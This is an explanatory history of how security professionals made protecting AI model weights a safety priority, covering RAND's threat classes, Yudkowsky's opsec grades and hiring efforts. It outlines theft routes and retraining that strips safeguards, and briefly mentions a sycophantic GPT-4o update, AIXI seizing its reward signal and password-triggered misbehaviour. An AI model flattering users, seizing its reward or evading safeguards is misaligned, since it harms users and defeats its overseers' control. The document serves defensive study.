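# How information security professionals made protecting model weights an AI safety priority

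## What model weights are and who might steal them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone who has them, the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) and enough computing power can run the model. Someone who copies the files can therefore use the model without the filters, monitoring and terms of use that the developer put around it. Preventing such theft is a job for information security, which protects information and systems from unauthorized access, use, disclosure, change or destruction. It has also become a concern in AI safety, where researchers had mostly studied how to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend (the alignment problem) and had studied much less how to prevent its theft.

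### How training produces weights

Today's leading models are neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and one more learned number called a bias, applies a simple function to the total, and passes on the result. People usually count biases among the weights. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ outputs f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

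Before training, a language model's weights are random and its output is noise. During training, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The training algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. If L is the error and η a small step size, each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w. The algorithm repeats this over a huge amount of text, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts. The result of training is a long list of numbers. A model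 with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a consumer hard drive.

The developer then adjusts the same numbers further in a second stage, using examples of good answers and rewards for desirable ones. Much of a public model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this stage and is therefore stored in the weights. Other safeguards, such as filters that screen prompts and answers, are separate programs. A thief can run the model without the filters and train it to stop refusing.

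### Why nobody can call a copy back

The best evidence of what happens to weights outside their developer's control comes from models that companies chose to publish. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of published text models that users have retrained to disable their safeguards. They write that enough retraining will defeat any model's safeguards, so tamper-proofing can at most make removing them tedious.

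They also compare two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI replaced it with the previous version on its servers. OpenAI can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, because it published the model's weights, which people download more than three million times a month. It also can't monitor how people use their copies or make them install a fix. Websites that host models can take one down, which stops casual users but does little to stop anyone who has already saved the file.

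Stolen weights would behave in the same way, except that a thief may keep the copy private. Fewer people would then have it, but the developer may not know that it exists and would have no website to ask for its removal.

A partial remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the weights never encode it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one result suggesting that this can resist hostile retraining ten times better than defences added afterwards. It works less well when the dangerous skill is nearly the same as a useful one, such as finding flaws in software, and customers often pay for those skills. In these cases, the developer has little protection except keeping the weights secret.

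### Why weights come before other secrets

Besides model weights, an AI company has other things worth stealing, including its source code, training data, model architectures, and algorithmic insights, which are methods and know-how for improving AI systems in general. RAND (2024), a nonprofit American research organization, nonetheless confined its study of theft to the weights of frontier models, those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time, for two reasons.

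One reason to protect model weights is that they combine everything expensive about a model in a single object. A rival would need the data, computing power and research to reproduce them, but only the architecture and some chips to use them. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens with a finished model. At that price, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than fifteen trillion tokens of output. These figures are from 2024, and the running costs are more out of date than the training costs, because newer models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A thief would need a lot of hardware to run a stolen frontier model for many users at once, but running it would still cost far less than training one.

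RAND's other reason is that protecting weights is feasible. Few people need to read them directly, because staff can use a model through an interface that doesn't expose them. The files are also large enough that stealing them takes time. Transferring two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours, during which an alert defender could notice. An architecture is harder to protect because it contains far less information, many more researchers and engineers have to know it, and someone can memorize it. Training data often come from public sources.

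This is a sound case for starting with weights, though how easy something is to guard doesn't determine how much harm its loss would do. A competent rival with its own chips might gain more from learning how a new training method works than from a copy of last year's model. RAND did not claim otherwise. Sella Nevo, who led the study, told Luisa Rodriguez that code, algorithmic insights and training data are also worth securing, in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

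### Theft, tampering and release

Security specialists distinguish the confidentiality of data from its integrity. In the US government's cybersecurity glossary, NICCS's *Explore Terms*, confidentiality means that nobody sees information without authorization, and integrity means that nobody has improperly modified or destroyed it. Stealing a model's weights breaches their confidentiality but leaves the original unchanged. An intruder could breach their integrity without copying anything, by planting a hidden instruction in the model, and every customer would then be using the altered version. Some defences help against both theft and tampering, but a company that prevents all theft could still release a sabotaged model.

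Deliberate release is a different matter again. A developer that publishes its weights has decided, rightly or wrongly, that the benefits outweigh the risks, and the benefits are real, since researchers and poorer users can study and adapt a model that they could never afford to train. Once the weights are public there is no point in guarding any particular copy, as RAND observed. Theft takes that decision away from the developer, and it does so for the models that developers have chosen to hold back. (Rivals can also imitate a model by training on its answers, a technique called distillation, without touching the weights.)

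### What a theft could lead to

Nevo's main worry is misuse, above all help with biological weapons. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without those safeguards. It is uncertain how much difference the model's help would make in practice, since an attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill. But Nevo argued that if a model can help someone do something terrible, it hardly matters that its developer has a better one a few months later.

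A stolen model's value to a rival depends heavily on the model's age. Nevo thought in 2024 that a theft might put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise be. That now seems too high an estimate, at least for a thief who could have downloaded a published model instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best published models less than a year behind the best closed models. Even a year's lead is still useful in a contest between companies or countries.

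A theft might also make developers hurry. A developer with a comfortable lead can hold a model back for months of testing, but it has less reason to wait if a stolen copy erases that lead. This argument rests on incentives, with no measured case to support it, and a robbed company might well slow down to repair its security. Still, commercial competition already pushes developers to put speed before caution, and a theft seems unlikely to relieve that pressure.

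A stolen model can also cause harm that the thief doesn't intend. Its developer may have held it back because it behaved badly in tests, or may run it only under close monitoring, with restricted internet access and staff ready to shut it down. The thief may not know the test results or have the monitoring tools. The thief also has no reputation, licence or customers to lose, and the risk of losing them is a large part of what keeps legitimate companies careful.

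### The possible thieves

Criminals mostly want money, although amateurs often attack for amusement. Nevo estimates that a hobbyist might spend a few days and $1,000 on an attack, while a large syndicate might use dozens of people and up to a million dollars. Competitors want to avoid the cost of training a model and may use industrial spies, but a company that sold a stolen model under its own name would face a legal risk that a government would not.

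Employees are a harder problem because they may already have the access that an outsider might spend months trying to get. The risk that someone with legitimate access will steal, leak or sabotage is called an insider threat. Nevo gave the example of a company where fifty employees can read the full weights and the chief executive is 98 per cent sure that each of them is trustworthy. The chance that all fifty are trustworthy is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, so a leak is more likely than not. The 98 per cent is hypothetical, and the calculation treats each person as independent of the rest, but it shows why security staff care so much about how many people have access. With ten people, the chance of a leak falls to 18 per cent.

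States can recruit or blackmail those employees, intercept communications, and break the law without fear of arrest. A routine operation by a capable state may involve hundreds of people and $10 million. Nevo said a top-priority operation could involve thousands of people and perhaps $1 billion. RAND sorts these attackers into five classes by capability and defines a security level for defending against each.

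As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. This is limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### How an attack works, and the terms for it

A defender starts from a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. A firm that fears extortion gangs will buy different protection than a firm that fears a foreign intelligence service. RAND remarked that discussions of commercial security often leave out the most determined states.

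Nevo described one kind of theft to Rodriguez and Harris. The attacker sends an employee a message, or lures them to a website, that runs hostile code on their computer. Browsers and email programs should prevent this, so the attacker needs a flaw in one of them. The most useful kind is a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker and the security community do not yet know about and so have not fixed. The attacker then moves from the employee's computer across the network to a server that holds the weights, perhaps using more flaws to get past encryption or avoid detection. The last step is exfiltration, which means moving the data out of the system without permission.

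An individual needs skill and luck to find a zero-day, but states can get them more easily. China, for example, requires any researcher or organization with a presence in the country to report newly found flaws to the government, which, according to Nevo, passes them to its own hackers.

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to get in, and it is bigger than most people would guess. It includes suppliers' software and, if they are on the network, the building's ventilation controls. It also includes USB cables, since anyone can buy one for $180 that lets a distant attacker control the computer it is plugged into. Nevo rated the software that AI developers use for training as less secure than most, because its makers rushed it to market and built it on large amounts of other people's code. Some of it comes with a warning that it is not meant for secure environments.

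Since any barrier can fail, defenders stack several, which they call defence in depth. If three barriers each stop nine attackers in ten, and fail independently, one attacker in a thousand gets past all three. But that independence is doubtful, because an intelligence service with fifty zero-days may have one for every barrier, and an employee is already past the first.

### The people who do this work

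Information security professionals who work on AI have varied backgrounds and roles. A company's own security chief, usually called the chief information security officer, is responsible for its security policies, staff and systems. Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before attackers do, and a red team is a group that imitates a particular adversary. Former intelligence and military cyber staff have carried out or defended against the kinds of operations that states run. Government officials write security rules and have classified warnings about foreign attackers that AI companies cannot get on their own. Some specialists work for outside firms. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND study, is chief executive of Irregular, which summarized the findings in *Securing AI Model Weights*.

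RAND's 32 interviewees are a fair sample of the mix. Eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies, six were prominent figures from the security industry, six were government specialists in information security and two were experts on insider threats. The other ten knew AI rather than security. The people RAND thanked by name include Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's security chief, and Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, as well as Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who are known for alignment research. Alignment researchers who write about stolen weights and donors who pay for security work have helped bring in security professionals, but this does not make them security professionals themselves.

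## Security in alignment writing before 2018

Alignment researchers were applying the computer security profession's way of thinking to the design of AI systems years before most of them gave much thought to securing an AI company. In November 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, also wrote down what it would take to stop a government from stealing such a system, but MIRI did not publish the document until 2022.

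### The security mindset

The phrase "security mindset" comes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and describes the habit of noticing how things can be made to fail, whereas engineers mostly think about how to make them work. Schneier tells of opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding no ants, only a card to fill in with an address so that the company could post some. His friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was more interested in the fact that the company would send live ants to any address that anyone wrote down.

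Yudkowsky built on Schneier in two fictional dialogues between a security professional and a philanthropist. The first, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), explains why a system can pass every ordinary test and still be insecure. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input can receive 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, random inputs arriving at a billion per second would take around 10²²⁹¹ seconds to hit one, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. An attacker who understands the program might find one quickly. Yudkowsky argues that the search matters more than the attacker's hostility. Any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes, including a capable AI system looking for ways to reach its goal, can push a system into states its designers never imagined.

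He divides the mindset into an easier and a harder part. Many programmers have the easier part, which he calls ordinary paranoia. They imagine an attack and block it. If they worry that somebody will read the file of users' passwords, they hide the file, then encrypt it, then hide the key. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to make it do so, and an attacker who finds the first two hiding places will probably find the next five. The harder part is to stop relying on the assumption that nobody can read the file. The computer can instead store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that nobody can practically reverse, so that someone who steals the file can't log in with it. To check a login, the computer scrambles what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash.

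Yudkowsky applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. If an AGI might begin improving itself while left running overnight, he would rather developers built it to measure its own improvement and suspend itself past a set limit until a programmer had checked it than argue about how fast it was likely to improve. This would be safe at any speed of improvement, as long as the mechanism worked. The AGI should also wait for approval before using a new capability, so that programmers wouldn't have to react in time to stop it.

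*AI safety mindset*, a page on the alignment wiki Arbital, compares AI safety with security. A training algorithm adjusts numbers to reduce an error and doesn't look for gaps in a defence as a burglar does, but the page gives an example of how things could go wrong without an attacker. The example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that acts to maximize a reward signal. AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that programmers would control the signal and so train the agent to do what they wanted. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent would collect more reward by seizing the signal for itself. This would not be a malfunction, since the agent would be doing exactly what its formula specifies. The page acknowledges that the comparison with security is imperfect, because an AI system should not be an adversary if its designers get everything right.

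### Why it did little to secure the labs

Someone guarding a company's files can't eliminate the adversary through better design, because thieves exist whatever the company builds. Model weights also can't be protected the way passwords are. A login server never needs to store the password, but the chips that run a model need the actual weights, so some machine has to hold them in usable form.

Alignment and lab security can also fail separately. Even if a developer's alignment scheme rests on very few assumptions, an employee could still steal a copy of the model on a hard drive. Guards and locks might prevent that theft, but they would not stop a model from deceiving its users.

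Alignment and security problems overlap more when outsiders can send a model inputs. An attacker who wants the model to misbehave will look for situations that expose any gap between its objective and what its designers wanted, so some alignment failures may first appear as security failures. Attackers would have trouble finding other failures, such as misbehaviour that occurs only when the model receives a password they don't know. Both kinds of failure involve the model's behaviour, not whether someone can copy the file.

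The second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), deals more directly with how a company works. The philanthropist has invested in a start-up whose drones will fly around buying and selling goods, and wants advice on making them secure. The professional answers that the company can't add security afterwards. A project this new needs experienced security people working full-time with high authority, including at least one co-founder. Even on an optimistic estimate, the project will take 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. An adviser appointed by the investors would have to win an argument over every inconvenient measure, and would soon run out of goodwill.

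This would have been good advice for an AI company worried about spies, but Yudkowsky was using the drones to make a point about alignment. The philanthropist defends the founder by saying that he does worry about somebody else building the drones first and misusing them. The professional calls this "utterly different", because people who fear their rivals are far more common than people who fear what their own system might do. Fear of theft is largely fear of rivals, which Yudkowsky treated as common, so a reader could easily have concluded that any competent founder would guard against theft.

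A reader who had worked in fraud prevention raised a different doubt in the comments on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Banks lose some money to fraud every year and spend much less on preventing it than security experts would like, and the reader asked whether this was a mistake. It may well not be one for banks, since they can reimburse customers, but a company whose model weights are stolen has no similar remedy.

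*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a prominent research agenda, listed five practical research problems related to accidents, which it defined as unintended harm from poorly designed AI systems. These included how to keep a system from causing damaging side effects while it pursues its goal and how to keep it from gaming its reward. The definition excluded model theft, which is deliberate and can happen however well the model is designed. This was a reasonable limit for one paper, but researchers who chose their projects from such a list would not have worked on lab security. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah later co-founded Anthropic, which would have its own weights to protect.

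### The case for giving research away

Many AI researchers at the time were trying to spread their work as widely as they could. In its launch announcement on 11 December 2015, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its staff to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world (Fortune, 2015). Safety was part of the reason, as Elon Musk, one of the founders, argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could dominate the rest. However, OpenAI also wrote on an early mission page that it expected in the long term to create formal processes for keeping technologies private "when there are safety concerns".

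Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave the question its most careful treatment in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). He judged that openness was probably good for society in the short term, because it spreads useful techniques cheaply, but he worried about the final stage before AI that far surpasses people. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, many developers will be close to the lead. A less careful team may then overtake one that stops for six months to build and test a control method, or one that accepts a safety measure that makes its system run a hundred times slower.

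Bostrom also gave a simple model of how secrecy favours large groups. In the model, an AI needs k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. A group of n researchers working in secret for y years then has all of them with probability (1 − e^(−rny))^k. If r is 0.01 and y is ten years, a group of ten is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed as a lone researcher when one idea is needed, and about 290 times as likely when three are needed. If the lone researcher obtains two of the three ideas from a rival group that has already found them, the group is again only about 6.6 times as likely to find the last one. This result is the same whether the lone researcher read the two ideas in a journal or stole them. The numbers are illustrative, and Bostrom himself calls the model too simple to be realistic.

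Bostrom discussed what developers might choose to share and what a government might seize, but not what a spy might steal. This omission weakens one of his more practical suggestions, that a project could start open, while openness does little harm, and close when the technology becomes dangerous. He recognized that a promise to share is worth less if the developer can withdraw it. But he assumed that a project is closed once it stops publishing, even though outsiders may still be able to get in and copy its files. A laboratory that has spent years hiring people who like to publish and working on networks built for sharing can't quickly keep intruders out. Bostrom noted that many of the best young researchers preferred employers who let them publish, because it built their reputations. That gave companies a strong commercial reason to stay open, whatever they thought about safety.

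Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement on these questions both within the AI safety community and outside it, and noted that many people feared that a few would control AGI and decide its values. Anyone with that fear had some reason to be wary of security controls and secrecy. Other explanations for the neglect of security, including a shortage of specialists willing to do the work, apply to the years after 2018.

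### Yudkowsky's six requirements

Yudkowsky thought that the openness of OpenAI had been a disaster. He was also in the habit of complaining that there was no good AGI project for a conscientious researcher to join, and one researcher asked him what a good project would look like. His answer, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, asks for:

- leaders whom people can trust with control of the technology
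- the ability to keep research secret
- strong operational security, or "opsec"
- a credible commitment to the common good
- a deep understanding of how hard alignment is
- enough money, talent and computing power to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious rivals.

By operational security he meant preventing the spread of the project's code, or of anything that would let someone recreate the code within about a year. His example of a thief was Russian intelligence. He wrote about code and intellectual property rather than weights, but he counted a running AGI as part of the property, so a copy of the finished model would certainly qualify. For each requirement he described several grades of performance. These are his grades for secrecy and for operational security, which depend on each other:

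| Grade | Keeping research secret | Operational security |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Staff accept that some colleagues want to keep code and ideas from outsiders | Strangers can't wander through the building |
| Improving | A closed group inside the project keeps its work to itself, with the leaders' support | A little brother couldn't steal the work; files are encrypted, and the closed group signs non-disclosure agreements |
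| Adequate | Everyone agrees to secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know | A major government couldn't steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort |
| Excellent | No such grade | Military or national-security protection |

The little brother comes from Schneier's old distinction between cryptography that stops a child from reading your files and cryptography that stops a major government. To reach the second level of security, Yudkowsky wanted every member of the project to pass screening like that for a government security clearance. The project would run the code on its own machines, not on Amazon's cloud. The machines would be in a room with no outside network connection, and guards with clearances would stand in the room.

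He set the bar this high because he thought any successful project would have to spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet align well enough to use it to stop others from building a dangerous one. During that time, anyone else with the code could remove the safety measures, run it at full power and destroy the world. He thought this would happen automatically if the code leaked to the public. If it leaked only to a few intelligence agencies or corporate spies, the same outcome would still be very likely, since at least one of them would get the alignment question wrong and each would be afraid of the others. He also worried about leaked ideas, guessing that the key ones would let a careless group build a lethal system with a tenth of the labour.

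Yudkowsky's scenario involves a good deal of guesswork, and he offered no evidence for the length of the period or for how quickly disaster would follow. Much of the case for security holds even if he was wrong about both, as long as a stolen system could do serious harm before anyone has worked out how to limit it. How much time security can provide depends heavily on circumstances. If the nearest rival is six months behind, perfect secrecy provides six months at most, which is why he made a long lead a separate requirement.

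He also doubted whether the top grade was worth trying for. A project would presumably have to get military-grade protection from an organization with that kind of force, and he did not see how anyone could then trust whoever was in charge of the project or expect them to serve the common good. He worried too about how the attempt would affect people's attitudes. On his account, a project could be safe from ordinary espionage, but it might lose its independence by getting the help it would need against a state's best effort. He even counted the project's own board among the threats, and wrote that an adequate board would not object if the technical leaders had a way to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to publish the AI.

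The document recommends recruiting computer security researchers to find flaws in alignment plans. Yudkowsky thought that almost nobody besides himself and Paul Christiano was doing deep work on alignment, and suggested looking for more such people among brilliant young security researchers as well as in machine learning. He also advised anyone determined to start a project without the right leadership to begin by talking to a security researcher. The only people in the document whose job is to protect the project from thieves are the guards in the server room.

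Few outsiders could have acted on any of this at the time. In a public summary of its strategy in 2017, MIRI listed "strong opsec" as one feature of an adequate project and said that no existing project met all the conditions. It promised to say more about those conditions later. Its own research was on making AI systems easier to understand and align. The detailed conditions were published on 30 May 2022, four and a half years after Yudkowsky wrote them down. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained under Yudkowsky's post that staff had wanted to release the document for years but had never managed a rewrite they were happy with, so they published something close to the original draft.

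## The search for security specialists, 2018 to 2022, and why few came

In February 2018, three months after Yudkowsky wrote down his six requirements, Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time information security expert to advise the organizations it funded. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Sixteen months later it still had nobody, and two of its staff explained the problem in public. In *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to consider retraining as security specialists. GCR stands for global catastrophic risk. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many people in AI safety came to the subject through it.

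### From theft to catastrophe

Zabel and Muehlhauser expected states and other attackers to target leading AI projects with growing skill and money, and they described two ways a theft could end in catastrophe. Somebody malicious or careless could steal world-leading AI and become the first to deploy a system powerful enough to transform society. Theft could also make a race between developers closer and less stable, and one of them might rush to deploy before finishing its alignment research or checking that the system behaves reliably.

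The second route may not need a theft. As they point out in a footnote, leaders will be more willing to spend time on safety checks if they are confident nobody will steal the technology in the meantime, so the fear of theft could be enough to make them hurry.

They also saw other uses for security specialists. Someone on a developer's security team could support colleagues who worried about accidents. Researchers with security training could study how far AI would automate hacking and defence, or work on cryptographic methods that would let rival projects prove to each other how they were using their computing power. Biosecurity research needed protection too, because a researcher who looks for gaps in the defences against dangerous pathogens produces a list of gaps that a state with a bioweapons programme would want.

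### Sixteen months without a hire

The new expert would have judged which security measures were feasible and how much they would deter attackers, helped grantees put them in place, and built a field of similar specialists. Candidates and senior security professionals repeatedly told Open Philanthropy that it was a "seller's market". Talented people could choose between jobs that paid six or seven figures and involved running large teams on interesting problems.

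ISC2 (2018), an association of security professionals, surveyed the security workforce and found that respondents' top concern about their jobs was the shortage of skilled colleagues. About 48% expected their employers to add security staff in the next twelve months.

Banks and technology companies were hiring in the same market, and most of the other difficulties Zabel and Muehlhauser listed were specific to the Open Philanthropy job. It would bring little prestige within the security profession. It didn't match a recognized post such as chief information security officer, so a cautious candidate might wonder what it would lead to. Open Philanthropy knew too little about security to judge candidates well. It also worried about letting a newcomer learn the weak points of the organizations it funded, and that grantees would feel they had to accept whomever it hired.

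A reader who had hired security consultants at $200 an hour or more found it no harder than other hiring, and asked whether Open Philanthropy wanted something rarer, such as new cryptography. The reply was that Open Philanthropy had tried a few consultants, who hadn't met its needs. It wanted something like a "security officer" who would work out how a state might attack a particular organization, build partly custom defences, learn how much inconvenience staff would tolerate, and train them. Experienced experts had not readily adapted their usual thinking to these unusual threat models.

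Some security professionals may not have wanted the job. Another reader, who had once tried to hire a security officer, said many acquaintances in the profession thought effective altruists were wrong about catastrophic risks, though a lot of them worried that surveillance could entrench a totalitarian state. A third complained that the form for interested security experts required a Google account, which would put off people who cared about privacy. The complaint is minor, but it fits Zabel and Muehlhauser's admission that they had limited context in the field.

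They proposed that people already worried about catastrophic risks learn security, ideally in a strong team at a company like Google, or perhaps at a signals intelligence agency such as America's NSA or Britain's GCHQ. At least one reader acted on this at once and got a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google. The reader with the sceptical acquaintances suggested also persuading people well into security careers to care about catastrophic risks, because good security judgement seemed harder to acquire than skill in machine learning. In hindsight, that looks like the better advice. *AI security*, a 2026 guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recommends the work mainly to people with security experience, since they can pick up the AI part faster.

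### The forecast and the jobs that followed

Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that work on catastrophic risks could employ 3 to 15 people with serious security expertise in 2019, mostly on AI. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 people within ten years. They called demand for more than 75 people "plausible" if AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated. People who had advised against the career in earlier conversations mainly doubted that there would be enough important jobs.

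There turned out to be plenty of security jobs. The best data come from *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), an analysis of AI safety and security vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Of the 3,654 postings, 683 were tagged for information security skills. Six AI developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek) accounted for 645 of the postings. Nearly half of these, 314, had the security tag, compared with 239 tagged for research.

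These figures cannot be compared directly with the forecast. Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated how many specialists the field would want at one time, whereas the analysis counts advertisements over three years, some of which may be repeats. 80,000 Hours also observes that many AI security jobs are conventional cybersecurity with AI tools. But employers fill some posts without advertising them. If only one in nine of the 683 postings was a separate job of the kind Zabel and Muehlhauser meant, the total would be 76, already above their higher figure with three years of the forecast left to run.

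They had looked for an adviser to serve a funder and its grantees, but AI companies themselves have done much of the hiring. At the nonprofits in the same data, the most common tags were research, policy and outreach. Newer employers are hiring too. In 2026, an organization called Security Level 5 advertised on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* for someone to design data centres that can withstand attacks by states.

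The funder is still short of such people. In April 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Grantmakers & Senior Generalists, Global Catastrophic Risks* advertised for an AI information security grantmaker to join the team that Muehlhauser leads. A grantmaker chooses which projects to fund, so this is a different job from the one the funder failed to fill in 2018. By 2026 it had also paid for the RAND centre that produced the study of model weights. But it also runs a scheme that pays people for up to two years while they plan new AI security projects. Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* gives the reason that most people who work on catastrophic risks from AI lack the security experience these problems require.

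### The case for an extraordinary effort

On 2 May 2022, Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim published the next prominent appeal, *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. Ladish had given feedback on the 2019 post and now worked on Anthropic's security team, after leading security at a cryptocurrency company and running his own consultancy. Heim studied AI hardware and governance at GovAI, a research organization. They argued that developing AGI safely would take "extraordinary information security effort", because AI systems are unusually exposed and the attackers are likely to be unusually capable.

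They began with the attack surface. The paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had 31 authors. In a project like that, each developer has a laptop and needs some access to the model. The code runs on rented cloud computers, other systems collect and clean the data, and an interface lets outsiders send requests to the model. Each of these depends on more software. The Linux kernel alone, the core of the operating system that such servers commonly run, has over 20 million lines of code. A developer's browser plugin might be stealing source code, or the antivirus program might be sending files to someone else. An attacker who can't find a flaw in the software can trick an employee into giving up a password, or persuade the help desk to reset it.

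Ladish and Heim thought it would be difficult to defend all this against ordinary criminals and extremely difficult to defend it against a state. They gave three reasons to expect states to attack. First, AI might soon bring military advantages, such as in drones or submarine detection, and states had stolen technology like that before. Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013, according to Muehlhauser's list of breaches. Second, AI companies had raised $216.6 billion in investment and held commercially valuable secrets. Third, officials could read the arguments about AGI that had convinced effective altruists, and might decide they had to get it before their rivals did.

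Ladish and Heim noted that whether a government attacks depends on what its officials believe. A government that thinks AGI is decades away may not bother with the companies trying to build it, while one that thinks AGI will decide the next war may attack them even if that belief is wrong. Ladish and Heim expected the companies to attract spies earlier anyway, because language models could write propaganda and code-writing models might help hackers. Chip designers and other suppliers were also possible targets, as were AI governance researchers if a state thought they knew something about systems under development.

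Their examples of past failures range from the theft of secrets from the Manhattan Project to hacks probably carried out by teenagers. The Israeli company NSO Group sold governments a spying tool called Pegasus, which cost millions of dollars and could take over an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything. By contrast, the hackers who took over Elon Musk's and Bill Gates's Twitter accounts in 2020 did so by manipulating a few Twitter employees into giving them access to internal tools. A group called Lapsus$, which had recently broken into Nvidia, the designer of the chips that most AI developers use, probably relied heavily on similar tricks.

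The Twitter and Nvidia cases are good evidence that rich technology companies were leaving themselves open to attacks that took few resources. They support taking ordinary care, which Ladish and Heim thought could have stopped those attacks or made them require far more. The Manhattan Project is more relevant to attacks by states, and it isn't encouraging. The US Army ran it from guarded sites and censored the staff's mail, but Soviet spies still got the design of the bomb, so a company could also make an extraordinary effort and still lose its secrets.

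They asked AI organizations to begin with up-to-date devices, encrypted messages and strong multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Staff training, background checks and some painful compromises would follow. Companies this important, they wrote, should have security similar to that of national governments. They deliberately put general awareness and investment ahead of specific controls, so even a chief executive who fully agreed with them would not have known how much security was enough.

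### Two objections

One reader agreed that it is extremely hard to stop a state's hackers but doubted that this mattered much, because very little of the research that advances AI spreads through espionage. This was probably true in 2022, because nobody needs to steal a published method, and researchers take what they know with them when they change employers.

The argument is weaker for finished models, since stolen weights save a rival far more than a published paper does. The proportion of ideas that spread through spying would also rise if companies published less, even if spying didn't increase. The reader conceded a good deal by adding, "Obviously misaligned AIs should not be leaked." A developer that isn't sure whether its model is misaligned would have to guard it before finding out. Still, a company could secure its weights perfectly and lose much of its lead through papers and departing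 staff, so part of the objection holds.

The other objection came from someone who had worked at two of the largest American technology companies and thought a company probably can't keep out a state without another state's help. Both companies ran custom firmware on most of their hardware, maintained their own patches for open-source software, and had large teams looking for flaws. They still had to trust that nobody had tampered with the processors they bought from Intel and AMD. The objector thought a truly secure company would design and make its own hardware and software. No individual would have full control of any machine, and every change would need approval from more people than the number of spies the company feared it had. If it suspected that two of its ten administrators were spies, it would require three approvals.

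The reader thought that a small company that rented Google's own tools could get 80 to 90 per cent of the practical protection that Google's staff have. Machine learning software would remain a problem, because researchers assemble it from many sources that nobody checks very thoroughly.

This is a strong objection to the idea that companies can solve the problem alone, but a government might not be able to solve it for them either. The reader also noted that the NSA and CIA have never managed to keep out every mole. Private efforts are still useful because most possible thieves are not top-tier intelligence services, and stopping the others leaves a company with fewer threats. It was an open question in 2022 whether anyone could protect a frontier developer from the strongest states. This was worth testing early, because any plan to hold a dangerous model back for a year of study depends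 on the answer.

The reader's most worrying point was that security costs money and slows people down, so careful developers may fall behind careless ones. Yudkowsky optimistically estimated that proper security would add at least a year to his fictional drone project, which would otherwise take two. If the same held for AI, a developer with a six-month lead would be certain to lose first place to avoid a theft that might never happen. The case for security is much easier to make if the measures require little money and time, or if every leading developer has to adopt them.

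### "A common view"

In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser said that, as far as they knew, their concern was "a common view" among people who had studied AGI alignment and strategy for several years, although those people disagreed about the details and about which risks were largest. This suggests that alignment researchers had not simply overlooked theft.

They offered no survey to back this up, and they were trying to persuade readers that security was important. But they were in a good position to know, because their job was to decide which work on catastrophic risks to fund, and staff at MIRI, OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute had commented on their draft. Yudkowsky's requirements, then unpublished, also support their claim. The claim covers only a small group, though. Someone who had joined the field only a year earlier, or who ran experiments and left strategy to others, might never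 have thought about spies. One commenter welcomed the post because security issues had definitely seemed to receive too little attention.

If the remark is even roughly right, the field's senior strategists knew about the danger, so explaining the neglect means explaining why people who believed in the problem did so little about it.

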